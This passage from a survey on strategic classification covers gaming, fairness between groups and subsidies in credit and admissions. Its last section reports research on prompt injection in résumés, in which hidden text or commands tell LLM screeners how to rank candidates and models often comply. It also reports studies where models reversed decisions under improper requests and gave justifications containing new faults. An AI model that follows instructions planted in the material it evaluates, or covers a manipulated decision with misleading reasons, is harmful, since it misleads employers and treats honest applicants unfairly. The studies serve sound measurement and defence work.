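Improving a model can also hurt the people it serves, even when nobody games it. In *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) study companies that compete for users by offering predictions. Each user picks a company that predicts correctly for them, if there is one.

In the smallest example, the right answer is 1 for 60% of users and 0 for the other 40%, and companies have no information to tell the users apart. A single company does best by always answering 1, which is wrong for 40% of users. When three companies compete, two answer 1 and the third answers 0, because serving the whole 40% beats splitting the entire market three ways. Every user can then find a company that gives them the right answer.

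Now the companies get better data, which divide users into two equally large types. In the first type, 60% of users need a 0, and in the second, 80% need a 1. The best single predictor now errs for only 30% of users. The companies still split on the first type, but they all answer 1 for the second, because a company that answered 0 would win only 20% of that group, less than the one-third it gets by answering 1. No company gives the right answer to that 20%, so the share of all users who are badly served rises from zero to 10% even though the predictors have improved.

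Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in simulations with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They used image features from five existing neural networks, and better features sometimes led to worse predictions for users.

An important difference between credit and this market is that applicants refused by one lender can try another. This helps creditworthy people who were wrongly refused, but it also helps people who will default find a lender that wrongly approves them. If lenders' models made more of the same mistakes, they would shut out some people in both groups, and the example gives no way to tell which effect is larger.

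### How gaming reshapes a curved boundary

Gaming can remove much of the advantage of a complex model, even for an institution that commits first. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025) show how in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*. They assume the cost of a change is the straight-line distance between old and new features, and that no applicant will move further than some distance *a*. The effective classifier then accepts everyone within distance *a* of an accepted point, so accepted regions grow by *a* in every direction and refused regions shrink.

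This does little harm when the boundary is straight. Everyone who moves goes in the same direction, so the boundary shifts by a and stays straight. The institution can compensate by shifting it back, as the lender did when it raised its cutoff for group A from 0.5 to 0.7.

Around a curved boundary, people move in different directions and the shape itself changes. The curvature k of a boundary at some point is 1/r, where r is the radius of the circle that fits it best there. Count k as positive where the boundary curls around accepted applicants and negative where it curls around refused ones. Since gaming adds a to the radius on the accepted side, the effective curvature is

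k / (1 + ak).

The table applies this to a few shapes for a = 0.5.

| Original boundary | k | Effective curvature | Result after gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted disc, radius 0.1 | 10 | 1.67 | Accepted disc, radius 0.6 |
| Accepted disc, radius 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Accepted disc, radius 2.5 |
| Straight line | 0 | 0 | Straight line, shifted by 0.5 |
| Refused disc, radius 2 | −0.5 | −0.67 | Refused disc, radius 1.5 |
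| Refused disc, radius 0.4 | −2.5 | None | Disappears |

However large k becomes, the effective curvature never exceeds 1/a, which is 2 here, so no rule can draw a tighter curve around the people it ends up accepting. Any boundary point with k below −1/a has no effect. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld call such points "wiped out". A flexible model may use much of its capacity on small dents that exclude bad risks, but everyone inside them then steps out and is accepted.

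Sharp corners around accepted regions become rounded, while new kinks can form around refused ones. Two accepted regions separated by a thin strip of refusals merge when everyone in the strip is within distance *a* of at least one of them.

As a result, neural networks lose their best-known theoretical property, universal approximation. Without gaming, a large enough network can come as close as desired to practically any boundary. When applicants game the model, no network or other model can do this. For example, no rule can end up accepting exactly the people within 0.9a of some point. Extra layers don't help, because the limit comes from how far applicants can move.

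Gaming can leave a class with fewer possible outcomes without reducing the data needed to learn it. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld measure this need with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. They construct classes whose VC dimension falls from infinity to zero under gaming. But they also prove that it cannot fall for any class that starts with a finite value and contains rescaled versions of all its rules. This covers most neural networks of a fixed design, which lose some shapes under gaming but become no easier to train in the worst case.

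### Islands

Because gaming enlarges the regions a model accepts, small details of a complex model become loopholes. Suppose applicants with an unusual combination of two features nearly always repay, so the model accepts anyone within a distance of 0.1 from that combination and refuses everyone around them. If applicants can move by 0.5, everyone within that distance of the accepted circle will move into it. The model then in effect accepts a circle of radius 0.6, which has 36 times the original area. With three features the volume grows 216-fold, and with ten about 60 million-fold.

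A made-up example shows how much accuracy this can lose. Of 100,000 applicants spread evenly over the two features, 100 start on the island and 3,500 start in the ring around it, close enough to reach it. On the island 90% repay, but in the ring only 30% do. In past data, accepting the island gives 80 more correct decisions than refusing it, so a flexible model with enough data will learn to accept it. After deployment, the 3,500 change their features to land on the island, and the model accepts them too. That is correct for 1,050 of them, while refusing them all would have been correct for 2,450. Overall, accepting the island now gives 1,320 fewer correct decisions than refusing it.

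The institution cannot fix this by shrinking the island. Even a single accepted point attracts every applicant within 0.5 of it, from an area 25 times as large as the original island. If the institution foresees the gaming, it will refuse the whole area and turn away the 90 good borrowers, whom a linear model would probably never have found.

These growth factors assume that all features are equally easy to change. Applicants can't easily change their age or the length of their credit history, so few will move into an island that depends on such features. The factors also describe areas and volumes, but real applicants cluster in some places and are absent from others.

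### How much accuracy is at stake

In the worst case, gaming can remove everything a complex model adds. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld place good and bad applicants alternately along a line, one unit apart. Without gaming, a complex enough rule classifies them all correctly. With gaming, no rule can exceed an accuracy of 0.5 + 1/⌊2a + 1⌋, where a is how far applicants can move and the brackets mean rounding down. This limit is 70% when applicants can move by 2 units and about 55% when they can move by 10. Real data seldom alternate like this, since people with similar records tend to have similar outcomes.

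They ran a simulation with less contrived data. They drew 25 good and 25 bad applicants from two round clouds of points, varied the distance between the clouds from 0 to 5, and let applicants move by 0.5, 1 or 2. They repeated each case 20 times, searching for the highest accuracy that any rule could reach after gaming. This maximum fell below 100% as the clouds came closer together and as applicants could move further. But when the clouds overlapped heavily, it was still well above the accuracy of the best linear rule.

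Both findings concern how well a rule can fit 50 known points. When the clouds coincide, good and bad applicants come from the same distribution, so no rule could classify new applicants better than a coin toss. In that case, complex models reach 100% accuracy without gaming only by memorising the points, and at least part of their lead over linear rules also comes from memorisation. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld suggest that gaming could prevent some overfitting, so losing the ability to memorise may even be useful.

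Another experiment tested whether gaming makes boundaries simpler, using random polynomial rules of degree 1 to 10 on a square field 200 units wide. When applicants could move only a little, fitting the effective boundary took a polynomial of about the same degree as the original rule. When they could move further, it took a higher degree because gaming added kinks. The most intricate rules became simpler only when applicants could move very far, because gaming then removed most of their boundaries.

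### Two tests that disagree

Two studies compare linear and complex models on more realistic data, with simulated applicants. *Strategic Classification: The Impact of User Information and Non-Linear Classification Models* (Visy, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, used loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. All the models were naive. The table shows their accuracy in per cent on 500 requests, before gaming and under three assumptions about what applicants know. A random forest is a model that averages many decision trees.

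| Model | Before gaming | Applicants know the rule | Applicants estimate the rule | Applicants imitate accepted peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 82.4 | 63.6 | 80.0 | 72.8 |
| Neural network | 83.6 | 55.8 | 80.0 | 70.8 |
| Random forest | 81.8 | 52.6 | 79.2 | 69.2 |

The neural network started 1.2 points ahead of the linear model but finished 7.8 points behind when applicants fully knew the rule. This is what one would expect if complex models contain more loopholes. With 500 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the 7.8-point gap is probably real, though it comes from a single dataset. A fourth model, which judges applicants by their nearest neighbours, seemed immune to gaming, but this is weak evidence because the program that searched for applicants' best moves failed in 45% of that model's cases. On artificial data shaped like two interlocking half-moons,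 all the models fell to about 52% when applicants knew the rule, so the linear one had no advantage.

Geary and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They trained naive linear models and naive neural networks on nine datasets, including credit defaults, bank customers and drinking water, where gaming is less plausible. They counted the cases in which the model's decision could be changed with an acceptable amount of effort. On seven of the nine datasets, the network had fewer such cases than the linear model. On the bank data, the shares were 13% for the network and 24% for the linear model. The main exception was a dataset on employees, with 16% for the network and 0.3% for the linear model.

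These counts may make the networks look harder to game than they are. Geary and colleagues set the gaming budget for each dataset so that gaming a linear model would succeed in many cases, which guarantees a high rate for linear models. Their method also finds only some of the ways to game a network, because it follows the local slope of the model and can get stuck. Visy's search started from the nearest applicants whom the model already accepted, so it could more easily find a distant, separate region of accepted cases. That difference may explain part of the disagreement. The two studies also measure different things, since successful gaming lowers accuracy only if the model was right to refuse the applicant.

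Geary and colleagues also trained networks to account for gaming. Accuracy on gamed data rose for seven of the nine datasets, for example from 80.8% to 85.5% for the bank customers and from 61.2% to 64.2% on a well-known credit dataset. This agrees with Proposition A.1, under which a flexible model can do better when the institution plans for applicants' responses.

### Are complex models harder to game?

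Defenders of complex models can reply that applicants must understand a rule before they can exploit it, and few people can work out a neural network. Visy's results support this in part. When applicants have to estimate the rule, each of them sees a small sample of past decisions and fits a linear approximation to it. The linear model then has no advantage on the loan data, and on the half-moons it does far worse, with 53% accuracy against 72 to 74% for the complex models. Applicants' approximations matched the linear rule almost perfectly, but at least 23% of applicants misjudged how a complex model would classify them.

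This protection is a form of secrecy that lasts only as long as applicants' guesses are poor. It also does nothing against applicants who copy people the model has accepted instead of guessing. On the loan data, imitation cut the neural network's accuracy to 71% and the linear model's to 73%. The imitators changed so much about themselves that, on average, they spent more than they gained.

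## Who loses when some applicants can game more easily

Some applicants can game a model more easily than others, which gives them an advantage unrelated to merit. In the running example, members of group A can raise their scores by up to 0.2 and members of group B by only 0.1, although both groups repay equally well. Whether this harms group B or only the lender depends on how many loans the lender can give and how it sets its cutoff.

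### Where unequal costs come from

Money is the most obvious reason some applicants can game more easily than others. Access to SAT preparation varies with income and race, as Hu and colleagues point out, and students who can pay to take a test several times can submit only their best score. The same fee is also a greater burden on a poor family than on a rich one. Hu and colleagues treat this as a difference in cost, because their model measures cost by the burden on the applicant rather than the amount paid.

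Applicants can sometimes game a model through people they know instead of paying. A young borrower whose parents have an old credit card can join the account for free, while someone without such parents would have to buy a place on a stranger's account.

Past discrimination can also make gaming harder. In *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, Keswani and Celis note that it often deters African Americans from seeking new credit lines, even though these can raise a score. They also describe how social media moderation tools flag posts by Black activists merely for mentioning race, so the activists spend time changing words or posting screenshots of their text. The posts were harmless, so gaming here corrects the model's mistake, but only for people who have time for it. AI writing tools may reduce this work for those who have access to them.

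A poor applicant may need the loan more and be willing to spend more to get it, which can work against a richer applicant's advantage. Hu and colleagues assume that, with all factors taken into account, any given change costs the disadvantaged group at least as much as the advantaged one. This assumption is plausible for test coaching.

### One rule for two groups

In Hu and colleagues' model, the institution knows how hard gaming is for each of two groups and the score at which members of each group truly qualify. It publishes one rule for everyone, because it can seldom use different rules for different groups, especially legally protected ones. Applicants then respond to the rule, and the institution counts its errors.

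The running example fits this model if "deserving" means having at least a 0.5 chance of repaying. The best cutoff is 0.7 for group A alone, as before, and 0.6 for group B alone. A lender serving both groups has to compromise between these cutoffs.

| Announced cutoff | A approved from | B approved from | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | A between 0.40 and 0.50 approved |
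| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 | A between 0.45 and 0.50 approved, B between 0.50 and 0.55 refused |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | B between 0.50 and 0.60 refused |

A sensible cutoff lies between 0.6 and 0.7. Raising a lower cutoff to 0.6 would exclude undeserving applicants without refusing anyone deserving, and lowering a higher cutoff to 0.7 would add only deserving ones. Within this range, any errors are undeserved approvals in group A and undeserved refusals in group B.

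Hu and colleagues prove that the errors always fall this way, however the institution weighs one kind of error against the other, unless a single rule can classify both groups perfectly. With one feature, the proof holds for any costs that put group B at a disadvantage. With several features, it requires costs to rise linearly, in which case applicants put all their effort into whichever feature raises their score most per unit of cost.

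Which group the errors affect depends on whether each further point costs applicants more or less than the last. Suppose scores are spread evenly, both kinds of error matter equally, and A's costs are a fixed fraction of B's. If each further point costs more, the best cutoff classifies everyone in A correctly, and all the errors are refusals of qualified people in B. If each costs less, the best cutoff classifies everyone in B correctly, and all the errors are acceptances of unqualified people in A. The first case seems more likely for exams, where the last few points are usually the hardest to gain.

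When each point costs the same, as in the running example, the institution in Hu and colleagues' model is indifferent between all cutoffs in the range. The lender, however, does best at 0.65, where its accuracy is 74.75%. It prefers small errors in both groups because a wrong decision about someone with a 0.49 chance of repaying does it very little harm.

Comparing error rates would not reveal the problem. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) studies rules that minimize the error rate of the worst-served group after gaming. In the running example, that rule is also 0.65, and it is equally accurate for both groups. But group A's errors are loans that were wrongly approved, while group B's are loans that were wrongly denied.

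### When places are limited

The lender above arrived at 0.65 by foreseeing how both groups would respond. Competition for places can lead to the same cutoff without any foresight. Suppose the lender has money for only half of its applicants and lends to those with the highest scores. If nobody gamed, the cutoff would be 0.5 and half of each group would get loans. But once applicants respond to that cutoff, 65% of them reach it. The lender has to raise the cutoff, applicants respond again, and this continues until only half can reach it. A cutoff of t lets in group A from t − 0.2 and group B from t − 0.1, so the share of applicants who get in is

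1 − t + 0.15,

which equals one half at t = 0.65.

Members of group A now get loans if their chance of repayment is at least 0.45, while members of group B need at least 0.55. Among 1,000 applicants, 25 members of B with repayment chances between 0.50 and 0.55 lose loans to 25 members of A with chances between 0.45 and 0.50. The lender simply ranked applicants by score and took no steps to counter gaming.

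The lender also has little reason to investigate. The 25 displaced applicants would have repaid 52.5% of the time and their replacements repay 47.5% of the time, so the lender sees about one more default among 500 loans. Applicants lose much more, because together they spend 15% of the total value of the loans on gaming without increasing the number of loans.

If the lender has unlimited money and uses a naive cutoff of 0.5, no applicant with a repayment chance above 0.5 is refused. Group A still gets more loans than group B, but the lender bears the cost of the extra loans, and deserving members of B lose nothing. Retraining doesn't exclude them either. With both groups in the data, it stops at a cutoff of about 0.58, which members of B can reach by gaming if their repayment chance is at least 0.48, although deserving applicants then pay more to qualify.

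A selective university has a limited number of places, and a firm may have only one vacancy. Credit is often not limited in this way, because a bank can usually find money for loans it expects to profit from. Colombia's poverty score was closer to the credit case, since the cheating itself did not make any poor family ineligible.

The displacement figures are calculated from invented numbers, and Hu and colleagues prove theorems without using data. To observe displacement in a real admissions round, a researcher would need to know what each record would have looked like without gaming and how well the refused applicants would have done if admitted. The Federal Reserve study of piggybacking measured how many points an added account could raise a credit score, but it did not trace who lost a loan as a result.

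### How a subsidy can backfire

Hu and colleagues show that trying to help group B by lowering its costs, for example by paying for test preparation, can leave both groups worse off. In their main example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Members of group A truly qualify from a score of 0.4 and members of group B from 0.3, because disadvantages already lower B's scores. Raising a score from x to y costs 8(√y − √x) + (y − x) in group A and 12(√y − √x) in group B, and approval is worth 1.

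Without a subsidy, a cutoff of 0.398 classifies B perfectly but wrongly admits 12.8% of A. A cutoff of 0.546 classifies A perfectly but wrongly refuses 13.0% of B, so the institution slightly prefers the lower cutoff. If the institution pays 44% of B's costs, the higher cutoff wrongly refuses only 4.8% of B. The higher cutoff then makes far fewer errors than the lower one, and the institution switches to it. The table shows what happens to five applicants.

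| Group and original score | Without subsidy | With subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| B, 0.32 | Approved, pays 0.78 | Refused |
| B, 0.36 | Approved, pays 0.37 | Approved, pays 0.93 |
| B, 0.45 | Approved, pays nothing | Approved, pays 0.46 |
| A, 0.35 | Approved by mistake, pays 0.36 | Refused |
| A, 0.45 | Approved, pays nothing | Approved, pays 0.64 |

Members of group B now pay a smaller share of a much larger cost. The institution is better off, but no applicant in either group is. Part of group A's loss is that unqualified applicants are no longer approved, which few people would regret, but group B's loss falls on qualified applicants.

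The theorem shows only that such cases exist. Another of Hu and colleagues' examples, in which costs rise in a straight line, has the same outcome, but the effect is trivial. The subsidy covers 0.6% of B's costs, and the cutoff moves from 0.550 to 0.552. The effect is larger in a third example, but there the institution changes its objective when it introduces the subsidy, so the subsidy may not be the only cause. In that example, both groups and the institution would do better on average if nobody could game.

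The paradox depends on the institution raising its cutoff. Hu and colleagues' safeguard is to keep classifying applicants as before while paying the subsidy. An institution with a fixed number of places can't do this, because the subsidy lets more applicants reach the old cutoff than there are places.

In the running example, suppose there are loans for only half of the applicants, and a subsidy halves group B's gaming costs so that they match A's. Both groups can now raise their scores by 0.2, the cutoff rises from 0.65 to 0.7, and everyone with a repayment chance of 0.5 or more gets a loan. The loans go to the applicants most likely to repay. But group B as a whole gains nothing, because for every hundred members, five more get loans while spending on gaming rises by the value of five loans. Members with a repayment chance between 0.5 and 0.6 gain, and those between 0.6 and 0.7 lose.

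### Unequal knowledge of the rule

Applicants also differ in how much they know about what the model rewards. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025) model this in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*. The institution scores people by a weighted sum of their features. Each applicant sees the weights with a random error of size σ, which shrinks as the institution discloses more. An applicant's cost of changing their features grows with the square of the change.

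Consider a single feature with a true weight of 1, where a change of d costs d²/2 in group A and d² in group B. Applicants who know the weight exactly change the feature by 1 in group A and by 0.5 in group B. After costs, they gain 0.5 and 0.25. If they instead see the weight with error and take it at face value, their average gains are

(1 − σ²)/2 in group A and (1 − σ²)/4 in group B.

At σ = 1, the gap between the groups disappears because neither gains anything from gaming. Beyond that point, group A loses more than group B, because its members can change more easily and so make more of the wrong changes. Avasarala and colleagues acknowledge that both groups do best under full disclosure rather than at σ = 1.

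More careful applicants weigh the information against what they already believe. The gap is then limited, and it is often smallest when the institution discloses a moderate amount. If applicants' earlier beliefs were about right, they spend their effort well when the information is exact, and they ignore it and rely on those beliefs when it is useless. They waste the most effort when the information is half-reliable, because they partly follow it, and group A again wastes the most.

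The groups may also start out knowing different things. Salaried applicants may understand how a bank treats payslips and tax returns, while gig workers may know more about how it treats irregular income. Publishing the rule can make their knowledge equal, but it doesn't change their costs. If the groups have equal costs, full disclosure closes the gap in average score gains. If group A's costs are lower, disclosure is guaranteed to narrow the gap under every rule only if A already knows everything group B knows about the rule. If B is better informed, disclosure may remove its only advantage.

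### Fairness constraints that fail once people move

Standard methods for fair classification require a model to accept similar shares of each group or to make certain errors at similar rates across groups. They usually check this on data from people who have not reacted to the model.

Keswani and Celis show that two groups can have equal acceptance rates even when getting in takes more effort for one group than the other. Suppose a model rejects half of each group, and the rejected applicants fall short of the cutoff by an average of 5 points in one group and 15 in the other. Those in the second group need to gain three times as many points on average. If each point also takes them twice as much effort, they need six times as much effort in total.

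Keswani and Celis tested this on census-type records of about 251,000 Californians surveyed in 2019, using linear models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They let simulated people change their type of employer, occupation and working hours, and assumed that every change took Black people twice as much effort as White people. Without a constraint, the model accepted Black people at a rate 11 percentage points lower than White people, and the average effort they needed to reach the cutoff was 2.23 units higher, on an arbitrary scale. Equalising acceptance rates only halved this effort gap, to 1.12. Constraining the gap itself reduced it to 0.04, and accuracy fell from 84% to 82%. But the model then accepted Black people at a rate 24 points higher than White people, so an institution would have to choose which kind of equality it wants. Because the researchers assumed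 the doubled effort, the size of the gap is not evidence of how much effort real applicants need.

A fairness constraint can increase the inequality it was meant to reduce. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021) compares the most accurate cutoff with one that gives up some accuracy for fairness. In this comparison, gaming is equally hard for both groups, and they differ only in their scores. The gap in their acceptance rates is zero when the cutoff is low enough to accept everyone or high enough to reject everyone, and it reaches a single peak in between.

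Suppose the gap at a cutoff of t is 2t(1 − t), which peaks at 50 percentage points when t = 0.5. The most accurate cutoff is 0.6, and the institution raises it to 0.7 to reduce the gap. Gaming then lowers the effective value of both cutoffs by the distance applicants can move.

| How far applicants can move | Gap with the accurate cutoff (0.6) | Gap with the "fair" cutoff (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 points | 42 points |
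| 0.1 | 50 points | 48 points |
| 0.2 | 48 points | 50 points |
| 0.3 | 42 points | 48 points |

Once applicants can move by more than 0.15, the "fair" cutoff becomes the less fair of the two. It had reduced the gap by refusing people just above 0.6, who came disproportionately from the advantaged group, but those people are close enough to the cutoff to get back in by gaming. Estornell and colleagues prove that this reversal happens for some range of gaming budgets if and only if the fair cutoff is higher than the accurate one. An institution that achieves fairness by lowering its cutoff therefore avoids the reversal. With enough gaming, however, the stricter cutoff also becomes the more accurate of the two.

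The researchers looked for the reversal in three datasets, on reoffending, law students' bar exams and crime in communities. With one feature at a time, the fair cutoff was higher in every case but one, where the groups hardly differed at any cutoff. With many features, they trained three types of model with two fairness methods and simulated the gaming. Reversals were common in the law school and crime data and infrequent in the reoffending data. These tests show that the necessary patterns exist in real records, but the gaming is hypothetical, and the crime data describe whole communities rather than applicants.

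Hiding the fairness constraint to try to prevent such reversals can harm applicants. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, prove that in their model secrecy reduces the number of qualified people who get in and raises gaming costs for both groups, because applicants aim at the wrong target. They propose publishing a list of possible constraints without saying which one applies, and report smaller gaps between groups in experiments. But they also prove that applicants who keep applying eventually work out the real constraint. The situation then resembles full publication, so the reversal seems likely to return.

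### Similar people on either side of a cutoff

Unequal treatment can also arise within a group. In the running example with scarce loans, a member of B with a 0.551 chance of repaying pays 0.99 and gets a loan. Someone at 0.549 would have to pay 1.01, so they give up and get nothing. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that any fixed cutoff within the relevant range creates this problem, provided that differences between people show up in their scores. However generous the limit on how much outcomes or costs may differ between similar people, some pair will exceed it.

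But these two people are almost equally well off by their own estimate. The first gains a loan worth 1 but spent 0.99 to get it, and so is only 0.01 better off than the second. Getting the loan matters more if it brings benefits that applicants did not count when deciding what to spend.

Zuo and Khalili's remedy is to draw the cutoff at random. If every cutoff from 0.60 to 0.70 is equally likely, the chance of approval in group B rises from zero at 0.5 to certainty at 0.6. The two applicants' chances then differ by 2 percentage points instead of 100, and the lender's accuracy falls by less than a tenth of a point. But this makes treatment similar only on average. If the lender draws one cutoff for everybody, nearly identical applicants on either side of it still get opposite decisions in that round. If it draws one for each person, even identical applicants can get opposite decisions. Group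 A also keeps its advantage unless the lender uses a different range for each group, which Zuo and Khalili's extension to group fairness allows.

Equal acceptance rates across groups do not solve this problem, because they depend only on how many people get in, not on which ones. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Independent Manipulation* that a promise to treat similar people alike creates another way to game the model. Applicants can make themselves resemble someone it has accepted, without understanding its decision rule. But they need to know such a person, which probably favours applicants whose friends and relatives have already got in.

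## Language models on both sides of job applications

Some of the newest measurements of people gaming a complex model come from hiring. Many employers now use a large language model to do the first reading of CVs. Such models, like the one behind ChatGPT, are trained on huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions. Applicants use the same kind of model to write their applications.

### How a language model ranks résumés

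The employer gives the model a job description, one or more résumés and instructions for judging them, all as text. The model replies with a decision, a score or a ranking. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that many employers use general-purpose models without adapting them to hiring, though business secrecy makes this hard to confirm.

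Applicants can change far more in free text than in a credit record. A credit bureau fills in a fixed list of features, and a borrower can alter only some of them, usually at some expense. A job applicant writes the whole document, can describe the same career in countless ways, and can produce another version with almost no effort. Any phrase might affect the result. The model also receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's words in the same form, so it may follow a sentence in a résumé as if the employer had written it. Security researchers call planting such sentences "prompt injection", and some use the term for any hidden text meant to sway the model.

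Gaming is likely to matter most where a screener can barely tell candidates apart, so the screener's accuracy on honest résumés matters too. Castleman and colleagues had language models write résumés that met the requirements of 186 real job advertisements. They then added or removed one to three qualifications to create pairs in which they knew which candidate was stronger. When the candidates differed by one qualification, the best of nine models, Claude Sonnet 4, picked the stronger one in about 90% of pairs, and GPT-4o-mini did so in about 55%. When they differed by three, five models exceeded 95%. Most errors were refusals to choose, which do little harm if a person then decides. On real résumés, accuracy was 9 points lower on average.

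Some pairs of candidates were equally qualified and differed only in signs of race or gender. Most models still chose one candidate over the other in more than a tenth of these pairs, and sometimes cited better formatting when the formatting was much the same.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four newer models on 210 invented résumés for 14 jobs in India and found that their judgments depended on how the question was asked. MiniMax-M3 lowered a software engineer's average score from 72 to 59.5 when the résumé lacked three required qualifications, but shortlisted every version when asked for a yes-or-no decision. When comparing two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time if it came first.

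### How many applicants hide text

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that software extracts from the file but a person reading the page would not see. Their detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

They call this a lower bound because the detector may miss cases. But their manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms, which leaves some 1,750, or 0.9%. To look for missed cases, they read 100 résumés that two different detectors had passed and found nothing hidden. That is reassuring but weak evidence, since the true rate could be as high as about 3% and a sample of 100 could still contain no cases. The real share could therefore be several times higher than 1%.

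More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden extra content and no commands to the model. This content was mostly lists of skills, along with work experience and requirements copied from the job advertisement. Going by the study's percentages, commands appeared in only about one résumé in 900 in the more recent of its two datasets, and one in 2,500 in the other. Two existing detection tools that look mainly for commands found only 5% and 7% of known cases.

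Extra content also works on ordinary keyword searches, and applicants were already hiding it in 2019, so much of what Zhang and colleagues measured is an older habit. Whether it counts as fraud depends on whether the hidden skills are real, which the researchers did not check. Some applicants may not know the text is there. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an article from Duke University, notes that they may have used templates that already contained it.

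The share of manipulated résumés has risen and then fallen. In the longer dataset, it stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, reached about 1.2% in 2024 and was back at 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the other dataset, it fell from around 1.5% to 1.0% between July 2024 and November 2025. Kingery reports that "the numbers rose sevenfold" over the same months. Both can be true if "sevenfold" refers to the number of manipulated résumés and the total number of résumés grew about tenfold. In that case, recruiters would have many more manipulated résumés to handle, although the average applicant would be less likely to send one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants have grown more cautious as employers learned about the practice, but the share would also appear to fall if applicants had become better at hiding the manipulation.

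No group stands out much. People with master's degrees hid text slightly more often than those with bachelor's degrees (1.26% against 1.07% in the recent dataset). Entry-level and executive candidates had above-average rates, while managers had the lowest. Technology workers accounted for the most cases because there are so many of them, but their rate was close to average. People with doctorates had a rate of only about 0.6%, but that is based on seven cases in one dataset and five in the other.

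### What hidden text does to a ranking

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text got anyone hired, partly to avoid harming real applicants. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured its effect on invented applicants. They asked two models to rank pools of ten candidates for an IT support job. They then added to some résumés a sentence that either praised the candidate or told the model how to rank them, without claiming any new qualification. In some pools, all ten candidates were equally experienced, while in others five had ten years of experience and five had five years. The table shows how many places a candidate gained on average when theirs was the only manipulated résumé.

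| Manipulator | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, command | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Stronger candidate in a mixed pool | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Weaker candidate in a mixed pool | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Among equal applicants, the average starting rank is 5.5, so an applicant can gain at most 4.5 places on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to that limit with either sentence.

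Baxi and colleagues conclude that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which understates the result for DeepSeek-V3.2 and commands. The five weaker candidates start at an average rank of 8 at worst, so a gain of 6.5 places puts the manipulator, who has half the experience, at an average rank of 1.5 or better.

The gains shrank as more candidates manipulated their résumés, and among equally qualified candidates they had almost disappeared once eight of the ten did so. Part of this decline is arithmetic, because there are only ten places to share. If a model always ranked manipulated résumés first, one manipulator would gain 4.5 places on average, five would gain 2.5 each, and ten would gain nothing. But with five manipulators, the average rank of the honest candidates would worsen from 5.5 to 8. Baxi and colleagues did not measure the effect on honest candidates, so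 the shrinking gains do not show that widespread manipulation is harmless.

Manipulation is also far from widespread. If 1% of applicants did it, about nine in ten pools of ten candidates would contain no manipulator, and nearly all the others would contain exactly one, which is the case where the added sentence worked best. However, the experiment used praise and commands, while most real manipulators insert hidden text listing skills and experience. The experiment also covered only one job and measured quality only by years of experience.

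The two models are old, but newer ones can have the same weakness. Roy and colleagues planted instructions in résumés and found that three of their four models often followed them when the system had no defenses. Warning the model to treat the résumé only as evidence, and marking its text off from the employer's instructions, could reduce compliance from about 96% to below 6%. A warning alone was enough for GPT-OSS-120B, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept complying under a combination of defenses that worked well for two other models. All four are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial ones.

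Reading the model's stated reasons is only a partial safeguard. Roy and colleagues made 2,191 comparisons of decisions with and without an improper request, either in the résumé or from an employee without the authority to make it. The request reversed 93 decisions, and each time the model's justification contained a new fault, such as counting a missing qualification as met. Recruiters can notice such faults by checking the reasons against the résumé, but they may find the reasons convincing if they read nothing else.

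### When anyone can write a tailored letter

Most applicants hide nothing, and many just ask a language model for a better letter. Employers may still lose by this, because they used to learn something about applicants from their letters. Economists call this signalling, after a theory Michael Spence published in 1973. Tailoring a letter to a job takes effort. If able workers find that effort easier or more worthwhile, they write better letters, and employers can learn from a letter even when the job involves no writing. This difference between applicants is useful because it follows merit, unlike the differences in the previous section, which did harm because they were unrelated to merit. AI removes much of this useful difference.

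Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs and attach a written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well each engaged with the particular job. Before ChatGPT, a one-standard-deviation increase in this score improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. By 2024, it helped only as much as bidding about $15 less, and the score no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully.

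The link between effort and scores also changed. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal got higher scores. In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that drafts a proposal with one click. Among proposals written with it, those that took longer tended to get lower scores.

Galdin and Silbert used the earlier data to model the market, then simulated it with proposals that carried no information. In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Abler workers tend to ask for more money, so they lose out when employers choose by price. Average wages fall by 5%, which roughly makes up for the less able workers, so employers come out about even.

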